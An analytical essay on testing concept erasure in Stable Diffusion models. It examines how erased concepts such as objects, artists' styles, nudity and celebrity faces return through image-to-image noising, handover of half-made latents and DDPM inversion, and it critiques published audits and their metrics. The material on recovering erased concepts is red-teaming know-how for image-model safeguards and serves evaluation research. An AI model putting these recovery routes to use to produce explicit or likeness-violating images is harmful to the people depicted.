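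Neither paper gives the range for Stable Diffusion. In the first, the class changes near the middle of the schedule. In the follow-up, which uses a different ImageNet model, it changes at 60 to 70 per cent. These positions don't apply directly to Stable Diffusion because schedules differ. Under the linear schedule that Lin and colleagues list for comparison, the picture's coefficient is 0.28 at the midpoint, while Stable Diffusion 1 reaches that value only at a strength of about 0.71. Stable Diffusion also works on latents and usually has a prompt. Testers would have to measure the critical strength for each model and concept.

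### What each range of strength can show

At low strength, any competent denoiser returns the church. SDEdit's bound keeps the output near the photograph, and cleaning up a lightly noised church takes little more than a general ability to sharpen edges and smooth surfaces. A church in the output is therefore no evidence that the model retained knowledge of churches. It would be more informative if an erased model turned a lightly noised church into an office block. The erasure would then have changed how the model treats visible churches, unless it had damaged the model's ability to denoise images in general.

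At high strength, the noised input no longer identifies a church. If one appears more often than chance, either the network's knowledge or the prompt must have contributed it. When the prompt is empty, failure to produce a church is weak evidence of erasure, because the original model also fails beyond its critical noise level. When the prompt is "a church", the original model succeeds at every strength, but at high strength so little of the photograph remains that the test is close to an ordinary text-prompt test.

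At intermediate denoising strengths, a church in the output can come from the input image, the network or both. The same success rate might mean complete retention of the concept in one experiment and pure copying in another, depending on the success rates of other models with the same input.

### The controls

The first comparison is with the original model, run on the same photographs at the same settings. The rate at which it returns the concept is a ceiling for the erased model. If an erased model returns a church half the time, the erasure may be the cause, or the original may also return one only half the time at that denoising strength.

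The floor, or copying baseline, is the rate at which churches appear in the outputs of a model that never learned the concept and has only the input and general knowledge of pictures to work from. A model trained on images of castles and town halls can complete a stone tower convincingly, and a classifier may label the result a church. The baseline should include such cases because they require no knowledge of churches.

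The exact version of this control would be expensive because it requires training Stable Diffusion from scratch without any churches. A research group could instead train a small generator once with churches and once without, then apply the erasure method to the version trained with churches. For Stable Diffusion itself, testers would have to use a substitute. Meng and colleagues' bedroom generator never learned churches, but it never learned outdoor scenes either and would probably turn the nave into bedroom furniture, so its baseline would be too low. A tester could also photograph an object that Stable Diffusion cannot draw from a text prompt and measure how often the object survives at each strength. This would work only to the extent that the object resembled a church in size and contrast.

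Tests also need to control the prompt. In a test built on inverted latents, Weng and colleagues used four increasingly helpful prompts: an empty one, "image", "object" and the name of the erased concept. With an empty prompt, the model uses only its unconditional prediction, which edits aimed at a name may barely change. The key and value matrices that such methods edit hold only 2.23 per cent of the U-Net's weights in Stable Diffusion 1.5, according to *No Concept Escapes the Audit* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026). If the erased concept is "church", a prompt such as "a photograph of a building" is not fully neutral, because many of the buildings a model has learned to draw are churches.

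Unrelated pictures serve two purposes. A photograph of a plain hillside, run at the same strength and with the same prompt, shows how often the classifier detects a church when the input doesn't contain one, including its false alarms. A photograph of something the developer did not erase, such as a bicycle, shows whether the erasure has damaged denoising in general. *Memories of Forgotten Concepts* (2024) includes a control of this kind in its inversion tests, using a reference set without the erased concept alongside pictures of it. The paper tests nine erasure methods and an unmodified Stable Diffusion 1.4.

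A tester needs several random seeds for every photograph. If the true rate is 50 per cent, the observed rate has a standard error of 16 percentage points over ten independent runs, compared with 5 points over 100. Seeds matter most near the critical noise level. In their follow-up, Sclocchi and colleagues ran 128 random trajectories for each of 344 photographs and found that changes in different patches were most strongly correlated near the noise level at which the class changed, so whole regions of a picture changed together. One seed may therefore return the entire church and the next none of it. Using the same seeds for every model makes the comparison fairer, but the tester also needs different photographs, because even a hundred seeds on one photograph are weak evidence about churches in general.

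### The retained share

With these controls in place, a tester can express the result as one number. Let O be the rate at which the concept appears in the original model's output, E the rate for the erased model, and B the copying baseline. Then

retained share = (E − B)/(O − B)

The denominator is the advantage the original model got on this test from having learned the concept, and the numerator is how much of that advantage the erased model still has. A share of 0 means the erased model does no better than a model that never learned the concept, and a share of 1 means the erasure made no difference.

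The next table shows invented rates for the erased concept "church" under an empty prompt, with 100 independent outputs per model at each strength. The last column gives the standard error of the share, calculated with the usual approximation for a ratio.

| Strength | O | B | E | Retained share | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.50 | 1.04 |
| 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.17 |
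| 0.7 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| 0.9 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.30 | 0.33 |

At a strength of 0.7, the erased model has kept (0.50 − 0.20)/(0.80 − 0.20) = 0.50 of the original model's advantage over the baseline, give or take 0.1. At 0.3 the share is also 0.50, but it is uninformative because the original model beats the baseline by only two churches in a hundred. One more church from the erased model would raise the share to 1, and one fewer would lower it to 0. At 0.9 the original model's advantage is again too small for the share to be informative, because the original model can no longer detect the church in the noise either.

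The most useful strength in this example is the one where O and B are furthest apart, and a tester can find it before running the erased model. A tester who chose the strength after seeing E might pick whichever setting gave the more striking result.

An error in the baseline also changes the share. With O at 0.80 and E at 0.50, using a substitute model that gives a B of 0 instead of 0.20 would raise the share from 0.50 to 0.63, while one that gives 0.40 would lower it to 0.25. The share can fall below 0 if the edit has damaged denoising in general or steers the model away from visible churches. The share measures performance on one test, under one prompt and at one strength, not the fraction of the original knowledge left in the weights.

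### Styles, objects and faces

The denoising strength at which copying gives way to recovery probably depends on the concept. No published experiment seems to measure it for different kinds of concept, but the averaging argument and the ImageNet experiments suggest how it might vary.

An object such as a church depends on how its parts fit together, so its class should survive up to some noise level and then disappear quickly, as the classes did in Sclocchi and colleagues' experiments. A church that fills the frame should last longer than a small one on the horizon, because more latent values contribute to its outline.

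A painter's style includes features of very different sizes, from single brushstrokes to the overall palette. Noise hides the brushstrokes at low strength, but the channel averages can preserve the palette even at strength 1. A model that never learned Van Gogh could keep the blues and yellows of a supplied painting and fill in generic brushwork, and a style classifier might label the result as Van Gogh. The copying baseline for a style may therefore decline slowly and never reach zero, with no clear point at which copying ends.

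For faces, the denoising strength needed to separate copying from recovery depends on whether the test checks for any face or for a particular person. The coarse oval of a head should survive a lot of noise, but the small differences in proportion that distinguish one person from another should vanish at much lower strengths. Once they vanish, a model without knowledge of that person would paint a plausible stranger. Recovery of an identity could therefore become detectable while the general shape of the face is still a copy. A detector that only checks for faces would not distinguish the recovered person from a stranger.

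Using a single denoising strength for all concepts therefore mixes different kinds of results. Lu and colleagues average their main results over ten objects and three styles. If the styles have a higher copying baseline than the objects, the average will not show this difference.

### Published sweeps

No published test appears to measure how often the concept returns in an erased model at each strength across the denoising range. No erasure method seems to have a full set of curves for O, E and B.

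Deng and colleagues use a similar method. They add noise to a latent that contains the erased concept, have the erased model denoise it without a text prompt, and measure whether the concept returns. But they vary the guidance weight and keep the noise ratio at 0.6. If that ratio is a position in the schedule of Stable Diffusion 1.5, the picture's coefficient is about 0.40, well inside the range where a church in the output could come from either the picture or the model. They take the procedure from a 2024 audit by Sharma and colleagues, who may have tested more than one noise level.

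The closest test to a sweep of denoising strength is Lu and colleagues' diffusion completion test, in which the original model begins a picture and the erased model takes over after 5 or 10 of 50 steps. For UCE, the concept appeared in 42.7 per cent of outputs with the earlier handover and 62.1 per cent with the later one, compared with 78.0 per cent when the original model ran all 50 steps. The concept therefore appeared more often with the later handover, but two points are too few to locate where copying begins. The retained share at the later handover also depends on a baseline that nobody measured. It would be 0.80 if a model that never learned the concepts scored 0 per cent, and 0.43 if that model scored 50 per cent.

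## Does an erased model finish a picture that already points to the concept?

In their diffusion completion test, Lu and colleagues give the original model, Stable Diffusion 1.4, an ordinary prompt for the erased concept, such as "a picture of a garbage truck". After 5 or 10 of 50 steps, they pass the unfinished latent to the erased model. They do not search for unusual wording, and they stress on their project page that concepts came back under the original prompt. The latent is therefore the only extra help the erased model gets.

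They erased ten objects (including garbage trucks, golf balls, churches and parachutes) and the styles of Van Gogh, Picasso and Andy Warhol. A picture counts as showing an object if a classifier ranks that object first. The percentages below come from the preprint and are given with standard deviations across runs. The main text describes averages over all thirteen concepts, but the appendix excludes the styles from the classification results, so the percentages probably cover only the ten objects.

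| Method | Original runs 5 steps (%) | Original runs 10 steps (%) |
|---|---|---|
| UCE | 42.7 ± 2.7 | 62.1 ± 2.3 |
| ESD-x | 37.8 ± 3.0 | 54.8 ± 2.7 |
| RECE | 36.5 ± 3.3 | 45.4 ± 2.8 |
| ESD-u | 32.5 ± 3.2 | 36.9 ± 3.0 |
| STEREO | 3.2 ± 1.2 | 21.2 ± 2.2 |
| Task vector | 2.4 ± 0.9 | 6.1 ± 1.5 |
| Gradient ascent | 1.1 ± 0.6 | 3.2 ± 1.1 |

The original model scores 78.0 per cent when it runs all 50 steps. With only a typed prompt, no erased model had exceeded 4.4 per cent. Five steps by the original model were enough to raise the first four methods above 30 per cent. RECE's result is the most striking of the four because RECE had held the prompts found by UnlearnDiffAtk's search to 7.2 per cent.

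The CLIP scores mostly agree with the classifier. But for RECE, the preprint reports a CLIP score of 28.82 at both handovers, while the classifier's percentage rises by nine points. One of the two identical scores is probably an error, and the classifier's percentages are more reliable.

### A half-made picture is not a noised photograph

The two handovers leave 45 and 40 steps to run, the same as image-to-image generation at strengths of 0.9 and 0.8. At those strengths, a noised photograph keeps its large outlines but loses its detail.

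A half-made latent has the same noise level but a different composition. With the DDIM sampler and no added randomness, which the preprint calls the standard setting for these models, each step leaves

z_t = √ᾱ_t · x̂ + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε̂

where x̂ is the network's current guess at the finished latent and ε̂ its current estimate of the noise. A program that noises a photograph puts the real picture in place of x̂ and fresh random noise in place of ε̂.

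After five steps x̂ is a blur, roughly an average of the many trucks that would fit, so it has no details such as headlights for the erased model to copy. However, the noise is not independent of the picture. It comes from the starting noise, and the original model, given the same prompt, would turn this latent into the same truck every time. In that respect a half-made latent is closer to an inverted latent than to a noised photograph. Guidance probably widens the difference. It exaggerates the effect of the word "truck" at every early step, so the outline may be stronger than in a photograph noised to the same level.

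Completion is therefore a better test of detail than of layout. The erased model produces any detail in the output, but the original model may already have determined the truck's position and size. A network that never learned garbage trucks might turn a boxy blur on wheels into a delivery van, which the classifier should reject, or into something close enough to a garbage truck to pass. Nobody has measured how often such a network would pass, so the copying baseline is missing here too.

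A second control, which the preprint's tables do not include, would take very little compute. The original model, with nothing erased, could finish the same latents with an empty prompt, which would show how often the latents alone lead to a truck. If that rate were near UCE's 42.7 per cent, UCE would have removed the word's influence and little else.

Completion is useful for diagnosing what the erased weights still do. It makes little sense as an attack, since anyone who can run the original model for ten steps can run it for fifty.

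### The earlier test by Sharma and colleagues

Sharma, Sarkar and colleagues (2024), in *Unlearning or Concealment?*, used the same handover, which they call partial diffusion, to argue that current methods conceal concepts rather than remove them. They used Stable Diffusion 1.4 with 100 steps and a guidance weight of 7.5. The original model runs a share ψ of the steps, and they tried eight values of ψ from 0.001 to 0.55. Their algorithm rounds the number of steps down, so at 0.001 the original model runs no steps and the test is an ordinary text-prompt test. At 0.55 the erased model takes over at the noise level corresponding to a strength of 0.45, where copying is a much more serious worry. The eight values cover far more of the schedule than Lu and colleagues' two handovers do.

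The methods tested were ESD-x; ESD-u; Ablating Concepts, which retrains the model to treat the concept as some substitute; safe self-distillation (SDD), which pulls the prediction for the concept's name towards the unconditional prediction; and SafeGen, a defence against sexual content. In the algorithm, both models receive the prompt for the erased concept. Deng and colleagues, who use partial diffusion as their main evaluation, describe the 2024 audit as bypassing text altogether, but that description fits their own promptless version better. When the prompt is present, the edited response to the concept's name remains active and may push the picture away from the concept. If the concept still appears, that is therefore stronger evidence that erasure failed, but if it doesn't, the prompt may be part of the reason.

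In some of the paper's pictures, the erased concept returns early. A Van Gogh appeared at a ratio of 0.25 with ESD-x, and nudity appeared at 0.089 with ESD-u, about as early as Lu and colleagues' first handover. However, a figure for SDD shows nudity staying erased. These are single examples, and the paper summarizes its results with two scores.

Both scores start from reference pictures. For each prompt, Sharma and colleagues collected the outputs of the original model and those of the erased model, and fine-tuned three image networks to tell the two sets apart. For an erased concept, the Concept Confidence Score (CCS) and the Concept Retrieval Score (CRS) are

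CCS = average of [1 − P(original)]

CRS = average of (2/π) · arctan(cos(output, erased model's picture))

P(original) is a network's estimated probability that the picture came from the original model, and cos is the similarity between two pictures in the network's internal features.

For erased concepts, a high Concept Retrieval Score (CRS) means that the erasure held, although the name suggests that the concept came back. The reference pictures in this formula come from the erased model, so a high score means that the output still looks like what that model draws unaided. High similarity to the reference indicates success only because the reference is chosen this way. The highest possible CRS is 0.5, because the arctangent of 1 is π/4.

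The direction of CCS is less clear. By the formula, a high value again means that the picture resembles the erased model's output, yet the text and the arrows in the tables treat low values as success. The numbers favour the formula. For SDD, three nudity prompts have a CCS of 0.99 from one of the networks, DenseNet121, and a CRS between 0.16 and 0.18. The other two have a CCS of 0.54 and 0.61 and a CRS of only 0.07 and 0.09. The two scores rise together, as they should if both measure resemblance to the erased model. (The version of CRS for concepts that should survive has a similar fault. Its formula falls as outputs come to resemble the original model's pictures, while the text says that a high value shows resemblance.)

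The ranges below cover all prompts for the concept and all three networks.

| Erased concept | Method | Prompts | CCS | CRS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Van Gogh | ESD | 2 | 0.18–0.72 | 0.03–0.37 |
| Nudity | ESD | 3 | 0.62–0.85 | 0.01–0.22 |
| Nudity | SDD | 5 | 0.54–0.99 | 0.01–0.28 |

If the CCS formula is right, the style came back clearly for *Starry Night*, where the networks gave the original model an average probability of 60 to 82 per cent, and less for *The Bedroom in Arles*, at 28 to 42 per cent. Most of the nudity results are closer to the erased model. This is weaker evidence against ESD and SDD than the paper claims, since the paper presents both tables as failures to unlearn.

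CRS can't settle the question, because its value depends heavily on the network used to compute it. For *The Bedroom in Arles*, the three values of 0.03, 0.12 and 0.37 correspond to similarities of about 0.05, 0.19 and 0.66 on the same pictures. Both scores also average over the ratios, which mixes handovers where the original model has done almost nothing with handovers where it has drawn half the picture. The networks learned to tell two models' outputs apart rather than to recognise a Van Gogh, so any consistent difference between the models, such as in colour or sharpness, would help them do so.

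Sharma and colleagues also offer a proof sketch. Their first proposition states that, for some ratio between 0 and 1, the erased model recovers the concept with high probability. This should hold even for a model that never learned the concept, because the picture is nearly finished if the handover is late enough. The proposition therefore cannot distinguish concealment from removal. Their definition of success has the same weakness, since it requires the probability of recovery to be near zero at every timestep, including late ones. Better evidence would be how early and how often the concept returns, and Lu and colleagues' percentages are much stronger on that point.

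### Why removing the word leaves the picture

Deng and colleagues think the failure is structural, because most methods edit only the parts of the model that handle text. Even in the larger SDXL, the key and value matrices hold only 13.27 per cent of the U-Net's weights. In their audit of Stable Diffusion 1.5 with "golf ball" erased, methods that blocked adversarial prompts still rebuilt the ball from a noisy latent. The gap between the two results widened as they erased more concepts at once. Their own method trains against the audit, so they have an interest in this result, but Lu and colleagues' figures for RECE are consistent with it.

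UCE's algebra shows how closely such an edit is tied to words. The supplement to *Unified Concept Editing* (2024) adds preservation terms along every basis direction of the text embedding space, so that the equation always has a solution. If those are the only preservation terms, each with weight 1, and the developer erases a single embedding c, the edited matrix simplifies to

W·x = W_old·x + (v* − W_old·c) · (c·x)/(1 + |c|²)

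Here x is the embedding of the user's text, and v* is the output that the developer chose for the erased name. When x is the name itself and c is a long vector, the fraction is close to 1, and the output moves nearly all the way to v*. For other text, the change is proportional to c·x, the overlap with the erased name. Deng and colleagues note that text embeddings share a large common component, so the edit can slightly affect unrelated prompts, and even the empty one, unless preservation terms suppress this effect. The correction does not depend on the latent, so a truck-shaped latent and a dog-shaped latent get the same edit.

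This need not matter if the word does all the work, and at the first steps it nearly does. For an ideal network, the difference that a prompt makes to the noise estimate is

ε(z_t, c, t) − ε(z_t, t) = −√(1 − ᾱ_t) · ∇ log p(c | z_t)

where p(c | z_t) is the probability that the noisy latent belongs to a picture matching the prompt, and ∇ is the direction in which that probability's logarithm rises fastest. While the latent could still become anything, a small change in it can make a truck much more or less likely, and the word moves the estimate a lot. Once the latent is plainly a truck, p is close to 1 and stays there under small changes, so the gradient is close to zero. The word then adds almost nothing to what the network gets from the picture.

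An edit that removes the word's effect, as UCE does when the substitute is the empty text, therefore removes most at the start and little later on. ESD reverses the effect, but the reversed push should also fade once the truck is visible. In a completion test, the original model runs the early steps, where the word matters most. The erased model takes over when the unconditional prediction, which the edit has hardly changed, can complete much of the picture.

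Comparing the two versions of ESD comes close to an experiment on this point, because they share a training signal but change different layers. Five more steps by the original model add 17 points for ESD-x, which edits only cross-attention. They add 4.4 points for ESD-u, which edits everything else, and chance variation between runs could produce about that much. So editing the layers that process the picture weakens the response to a clearer latent, though a third of ESD-u's pictures still show the concept.

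Fine-tuning can also change the unconditional prediction unintentionally. *Set You Straight* (2025) describes how such training steers the prediction for the concept's prompt away from pictures of the concept. The same weights produce the prediction for an empty prompt, so that prediction may also shift by an uncontrolled amount. *ACE* (2025) deliberately trains the unconditional prediction to make erasure hold during image editing.

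RECE doesn't quite fit the structural explanation. It edits the same matrices as UCE but scores 17 points lower at the second handover. One possible reason is that each extra embedding it erases overlaps with more of the prompt's ordinary text, so the edit disturbs more than the name. If so, an edit's effect depends on how much text it covers as well as on its location.

### Avoidance or removal

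*Where Do Erased Concepts Go in Diffusion Models?*, a workshop paper by Lu, Kriplani and colleagues, first proposed two accounts of what an erasure method does. In guidance-based avoidance, the model no longer steers towards the concept when the prompt names it, but could still draw it. In destruction-based removal, the model still steers towards the concept, but the concept itself becomes unlikely. The NeurIPS version by Lu and colleagues defines removal more precisely as lowering the concept's unconditional likelihood, potentially to zero.

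If erasure only makes a model avoid the concept, the model should complete the concept in a completion test once the latent shows enough of it, and should do so more often after the later handover. If erasure removes the concept, the model should fail after both handovers, unless the latent already shows so much of the concept that the model can finish the picture by copying.

UCE, ESD-x, RECE and ESD-u behave as avoidance predicts, while gradient ascent and task vectors behave as removal predicts. RECE is in the first group despite its strength against searched prompts. ESD-u's response stays flat when the handover comes later, which suggests that something beyond the steering has changed.

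STEREO is hard to place. It never drew the concept from a plain prompt and did so in only 3.2 per cent of completions at the first handover, but in 21.2 per cent at the second. Odds bring out how unusual this is. At the first handover, STEREO produced about 3 pictures with the concept for every 97 without it, and at the second about 21 for every 79, so the odds rose roughly eightfold. Over the same five steps they rose about twofold for UCE and ESD-x, and between two and a half and three times for task vectors and gradient ascent. It looks as though the extra steps supply a similar amount of evidence to most of the models, and the methods differ mainly in how unlikely they made the concept beforehand. (This is a rough comparison. The averages hide differences between concepts, and the counts for gradient ascent are very small.)

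The jump has at least three possible explanations. STEREO may steer away from the concept strongly enough to override a faint outline but not a clearer one. That would be avoidance, which fits STEREO's method of finding training cases by searching for prompts. Alternatively, STEREO may have removed part of the knowledge, leaving the model able to finish a clearer outline but not a faint one. Or the later latent may contain so much of the object that even a model without the knowledge would sometimes finish it.

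Pure copying is the least likely of these explanations. The task-vector model received latents from the same second handover and finished the concept in only 6.1 per cent of them, although task vectors leave more general drawing ability intact than STEREO does. The comparison isn't decisive, because subtracting a task vector could also make a model avoid completing a visible truck, and its score would then be lower than copying alone would produce. Rerunning STEREO's ten-step latents with an empty prompt would help. If the concept then appeared in far more than 21.2 per cent of pictures, the case for avoidance would be strong, because the prompt must have been suppressing the concept.

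Lu and colleagues ran a related test without supplying a picture. They add extra random noise after each denoising step, so that the latent moves further than it normally would, and keep the best of 24 attempts by CLIP score. The concept returned in 30.7 per cent of cases for ESD-x, 27.7 for ESD-u, 21.9 for UCE, 13.0 for RECE and 11.0 for task vectors, but in only 2.7 for gradient ascent and 1.1 for STEREO. Supplying a picture helped bring the concept back in STEREO, but random exploration rarely did, which suggests that the model's remaining ability to produce the concept depends on a fairly specific starting point.

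The images that erased models draw in place of a concept are further evidence. Lu and colleagues increased the strength of each edit in stages and generated 25 pictures per concept from its name. Models edited with gradient ascent or task vectors tended to settle on one consistent alternative, while those edited with ESD-x or ESD-u drew a variety of things, much as a model does with no useful prompt. The workshop paper calls the consistent alternatives "memory sinks" and reports that the original model could already draw them. This fits the idea that a removal method leaves the steering toward the missing concept intact, so the model produces the closest concept it can still draw.

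None of this proves that gradient ascent removes the concept completely. It trains the model to make larger errors on pictures of the concept, and a model can do that by recognising trucks and responding to them wrongly. A model that had never learned trucks would instead restore the blurred picture as well as it could. Both would score low with a truck classifier, so the two accounts describe the models' behaviour better than they describe what the weights contain. Lu and colleagues say that the division is not absolute, and that an avoidance method can also yield consistent replacements. Task vectors, for example, look like removal in this test but did worse when Lu and colleagues masked a region of a painting.

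### The cost of resistance

The methods that resist completion also scored lowest on the twelve unerased concepts (ten pictures each): 52.2 per cent for gradient ascent, 52.8 for STEREO and 60.4 for task vectors, compared with 75.0 for UCE. Lu and colleagues describe this on an earlier project page as a trade-off that comes with robustness.

As with the searched prompts, general damage may explain part of the low completion scores. The published figures allow a rough estimate of its effect if we assume that it lowers scores for every concept by the same proportion. Gradient ascent keeps 70 per cent of UCE's accuracy on unrelated concepts (52.2/75.0). If it had erased no more than UCE and differed only in this damage, it should have finished the concept at the second handover in about 43 per cent of pictures (0.70 × 62.1).

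| Method | Expected from general damage alone (%) | Observed at 10 steps (%) | Share of the drop from UCE's score that damage explains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 43 | 3.2 | 0.32 |
| STEREO | 44 | 21.2 | 0.45 |
| Task vector | 50 | 6.1 | 0.22 |

By this estimate, damage accounts for about a third of gradient ascent's resistance and nearly half of STEREO's. The rest is specific to the erased concept. Task vectors perform best, with almost as much resistance as gradient ascent and less damage elsewhere.

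The true share of damage could be larger, because the unrelated concepts are not similar to the erased one. When a developer erases garbage trucks, the other concepts in the test include a fish, a horn and a golf ball. An edit that ruined every kind of truck would hardly lower this score, but it would stop the model from finishing a picture of a garbage truck. Lu and colleagues find that removal methods affect related concepts more. They also point out that nobody has agreed how far an erasure should extend, and ask whether erasing Van Gogh should also erase Edvard Munch.

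The test of unrelated concepts also starts from pure noise and a prompt, while completion starts from a half-made picture. For a model with garbage trucks erased, the matching control would be to complete a half-made church. If a gradient-ascent model also spoiled the church, its 3.2 per cent result would be weak evidence about trucks.

Each figure also describes a single setting of an adjustable method. Lu and colleagues cut gradient ascent from 60 training steps to 10 for garbage trucks and English springer spaniels. They subtracted the task vector at 1.75 times its length. More training or a larger multiple would presumably increase resistance but lower accuracy on unrelated concepts. A fair ranking would require adjusting every method to the same accuracy on unrelated concepts, say 70 per cent, and then comparing completion scores. ESD-u, RECE and ESD-x are already within two points of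 that level and finish the concept in 37 to 55 per cent of pictures at the second handover. Whether a smaller multiple of the task vector would still beat them at 70 per cent is an open question, but it would be easy to test because changing the multiple requires no new training.

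## Do erased models reproduce faces and nudity from a supplied image?

The completion percentages cover everyday objects, but providers usually want erasure for people and nudity. Lu and colleagues, for example, present MACE as a way to protect celebrities' portrait rights and prevent explicit content. Das and colleagues tested erased models with pictures instead of typed requests. Because the models returned the faces and nudity almost unchanged, Das and colleagues concluded that erasure had never removed either. That doesn't follow, because the test gives the model nearly everything it needs to rebuild the picture.

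### The reconstruction experiment

Das and colleagues used SDXL to generate 50 pictures for each of nine concepts: six public figures, nudity, and two copyrighted characters (Grumpy Cat and R2-D2). They considered using real pictures but found no large collections for nudity or the characters, and the one set of celebrity photographs they knew of doesn't include names.

The researchers then gave the pictures to Stable Diffusion 1.5, both in its original form and after erasure with Moderator, MACE or UCE. They used DDPM inversion to compute the noise that would rebuild each picture, then ran the sampler with that noise and an empty prompt. The procedure included no edits, so a perfect output would be identical to the supplied picture. They ran the whole experiment five times.

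Two measures compare the output with the supplied picture. LPIPS, a perceptual distance, measures how much the two pictures differ in the internal features of an image-recognition network, from 0 for identical pictures to 1 for the greatest difference. Pixel error adds up the differences in colour and runs from 0 to about 887. If colour values are scaled from 0 to 1, an error of 12.2 means a typical value is off by 1.4 per cent. Das and colleagues count an erasure as effective if it raises both measures above the original model's and lowers the CLIP score for the concept.

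For nudity, LPIPS was 0.01 and pixel error about 12.2, with or without erasure. For faces, LPIPS ranged from 0.13 to 0.20 in the original model and from 0.09 to 0.17 in the erased ones, which means many erased models reproduced the face more faithfully than the original did. When the group repeated the face experiment with a celebrity classifier, the classifier recognised the right person at a rate of 0.86 or higher after every erasure. The table gives the pixel errors, with the classifier's rate in brackets.

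| Concept | Original | Moderator | MACE | UCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Angelina Jolie | 82.2 (0.92) | 117.3 (0.86) | 47.8 (1.00) | 47.8 (1.00) |
| Taylor Swift | 83.2 (0.94) | 56.6 (1.00) | 56.5 (0.98) | 103.5 (0.88) |
| Brad Pitt | 100.2 (0.94) | 69.4 (0.99) | 69.3 (0.99) | 69.3 (0.99) |
| Elon Musk | 157.3 (0.84) | 110.2 (0.94) | 80.6 (1.00) | 80.6 (1.00) |
| Donald Trump | 109.4 (0.89) | 85.2 (0.96) | 85.2 (0.96) | 112.7 (0.90) |
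| Joe Biden | 148.3 (0.84) | 83.9 (0.96) | 83.9 (0.97) | 136.6 (0.86) |
| Nudity | 12.2 | 12.2 | 12.2 | 12.2 |
| Grumpy Cat | 33.0 | 33.1 | 33.0 | 33.1 |
| R2-D2 | 38.0 | 38.1 | 38.1 | 38.0 |

Das and colleagues single out two cases where erasure somewhat hindered reconstruction: Moderator for Angelina Jolie and UCE for Taylor Swift. They report that even in these cases the output faces looked nearly identical to the input faces, apart from fainter skin lines and a slight change in skin tone.

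### Why the models rebuild the same picture

DDPM inversion computes each noise map to correct any error in the network's prediction. According to *An Edit Friendly DDPM Noise Space*, any sequence of images that begins with the supplied one yields noise maps that reconstruct it. There is roughly one map per step, each as large as the latent, so over 50 steps the maps hold about 50 times as many numbers as the latent they reproduce. Das and colleagues apply the erasure to the pipeline's model before supplying the images, which implies that the same edited model computes the noise maps and then uses them. If so, the erasure should make no difference to the output.

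The nudity results fit this prediction closely. The four pixel errors range from 12.19 to 12.22, while the standard deviation over repeats is about 1. In the appendix, two more defences designed for nudity score 12.21 and 12.20. One of them, SafeGen, edits the U-Net's self-attention layers.

Exact inversion explains why all five defences fail. Das and colleagues conjecture instead that the defences depend on the text prompt, so an empty prompt gives them nothing to act on. That would account for UCE and MACE, which edit cross-attention. Das and colleagues extend the conjecture to Moderator because its task vector comes from overfitting the model to pictures paired with prompts. But SafeGen's result is hard to reconcile with it. SafeGen edits self-attention layers, which don't read the prompt, and this changed the pixel error by only 0.01.

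The face results are less consistent. If inversion were exact, the original and erased models would have the same error, but their errors differ. Yet for every person, at least two erased models have errors within 0.1 of each other, although the methods edit the network in different ways. This suggests that these runs reached a minimum error set by something the models share, such as the encoder and decoder or the inversion program. The larger errors must have another cause, which is unlikely to be erasure because the unedited model has the largest error for three of the six people.

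Results from a second inversion method, LEDITS++, which uses a different sampler, support this reading. The original model and MACE both had a pixel error of 21.32 for Taylor Swift, and their errors for Brad Pitt were 26.45 and 26.44. The erased models' apparent advantage disappears with this method, so it probably came from the DDPM inversion runs. A numerical fault could explain it more simply than Das and colleagues' suggestion that diffusion models rely on different weights for generating and editing. According to the inversion paper, DDPM inversion reconstructs an image to machine precision only if the program corrects for rounding errors as it runs. Without that correction, the reconstruction would drift from the original image.

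The baseline also varies within the paper. In a later comparison of editing tools, Das and colleagues report an LPIPS of 0.03 to 0.06 for the original model on the same six people, instead of 0.13 to 0.20, and the classifier recognises them at rates of 0.97 to 1.00. They don't explain the change. Against the later baseline, every erased model would have rebuilt the faces slightly worse than the original did.

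### Does reconstruction prove that the concept survived?

At each sampling step, the network defines a probability distribution over the next, slightly less noisy latent. Das and colleagues argue that if the model can rebuild an unacceptable picture, the picture persists in those distributions, and the weights that generate it remain in the model.

But each of these distributions is a bell curve around the network's prediction, which gives every possible latent some probability, so a picture of anything persists in this sense. A more useful measure is how improbable the required noise is. For a single noise value n, the probability density is proportional to exp(−n²/2). In the earlier worked example, a network that predicted the picture well needed a noise value of 3, while a much worse one needed 9, which is about 4 × 10¹⁵ times less likely.

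Any damage from erasure would therefore appear in the size of the noise maps, which Das and colleagues don't report. They already had the maps, so comparing sizes would have taken almost no extra work. The fair baseline is the original model's maps for the same pictures, because this inversion method produces larger noise than ordinary sampling even with an unedited model.

*Memories of Forgotten Concepts* measures likelihood, using an inversion method that computes only a starting latent. For each model, it inverts pictures of the erased concept and ordinary photographs from the COCO collection. It measures how far the likelihoods of each set's latents are from those of random noise, then divides the distance for the erased concept by the distance for the COCO photographs. A ratio near 1 means that latents for the erased concept are about as likely as those for ordinary photographs. Across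 nine methods and six concepts, including nudity, the highest ratio was 2.49, for parachutes erased with ESD. Many erased models had about the same ratio as the original model.

This is better evidence than reconstruction alone, because erasure could have made the latents less likely and mostly didn't. It still lacks a copying baseline. A model that had learned people, skin and swimwear but no nudity might also assign such pictures a fairly high likelihood. The paper doesn't try to separate the two cases. It defines memory as the ability to generate a picture, whether from training examples or generalisation.

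A control with a scrambled picture gives some idea of how much this kind of inversion can rebuild. The researchers cut a photograph of a church into patches, shuffled them, and passed the result through a model with churches erased. The model rebuilt the shuffled picture poorly, scoring 15 decibels, where the researchers treat 25 as high quality. The negative log-likelihood of its latent was 23,890, compared with 23,050 for the intact church. Random noise of the same size (16,384 values) would average about 23,250, with a standard deviation of about 90, so the intact church lies about two standard deviations from ordinary noise and the shuffled one about seven. So inversion doesn't rebuild every picture equally well. But a shuffled church is a poor substitute for an unfamiliar face, because the face resembles thousands that the model has learned.

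A better control for Das and colleagues' procedure would be a cartoon character drawn for the test and never published. If inversion alone explains the reconstructions, the original Stable Diffusion 1.5 should rebuild this new character about as closely as it rebuilds R2-D2. The original model's rate would then equal the copying baseline, and the retained share would be zero divided by zero.

*Safe and Reliable Diffusion Models via Subspace Projection* (2025) found that Stable Diffusion 2.1 still generates nudity from text prompts, even though its training data was filtered. If it were used as a baseline for nudity, a high score would therefore be ambiguous, because the nudity could come from the supplied image or from what the model learned in training.

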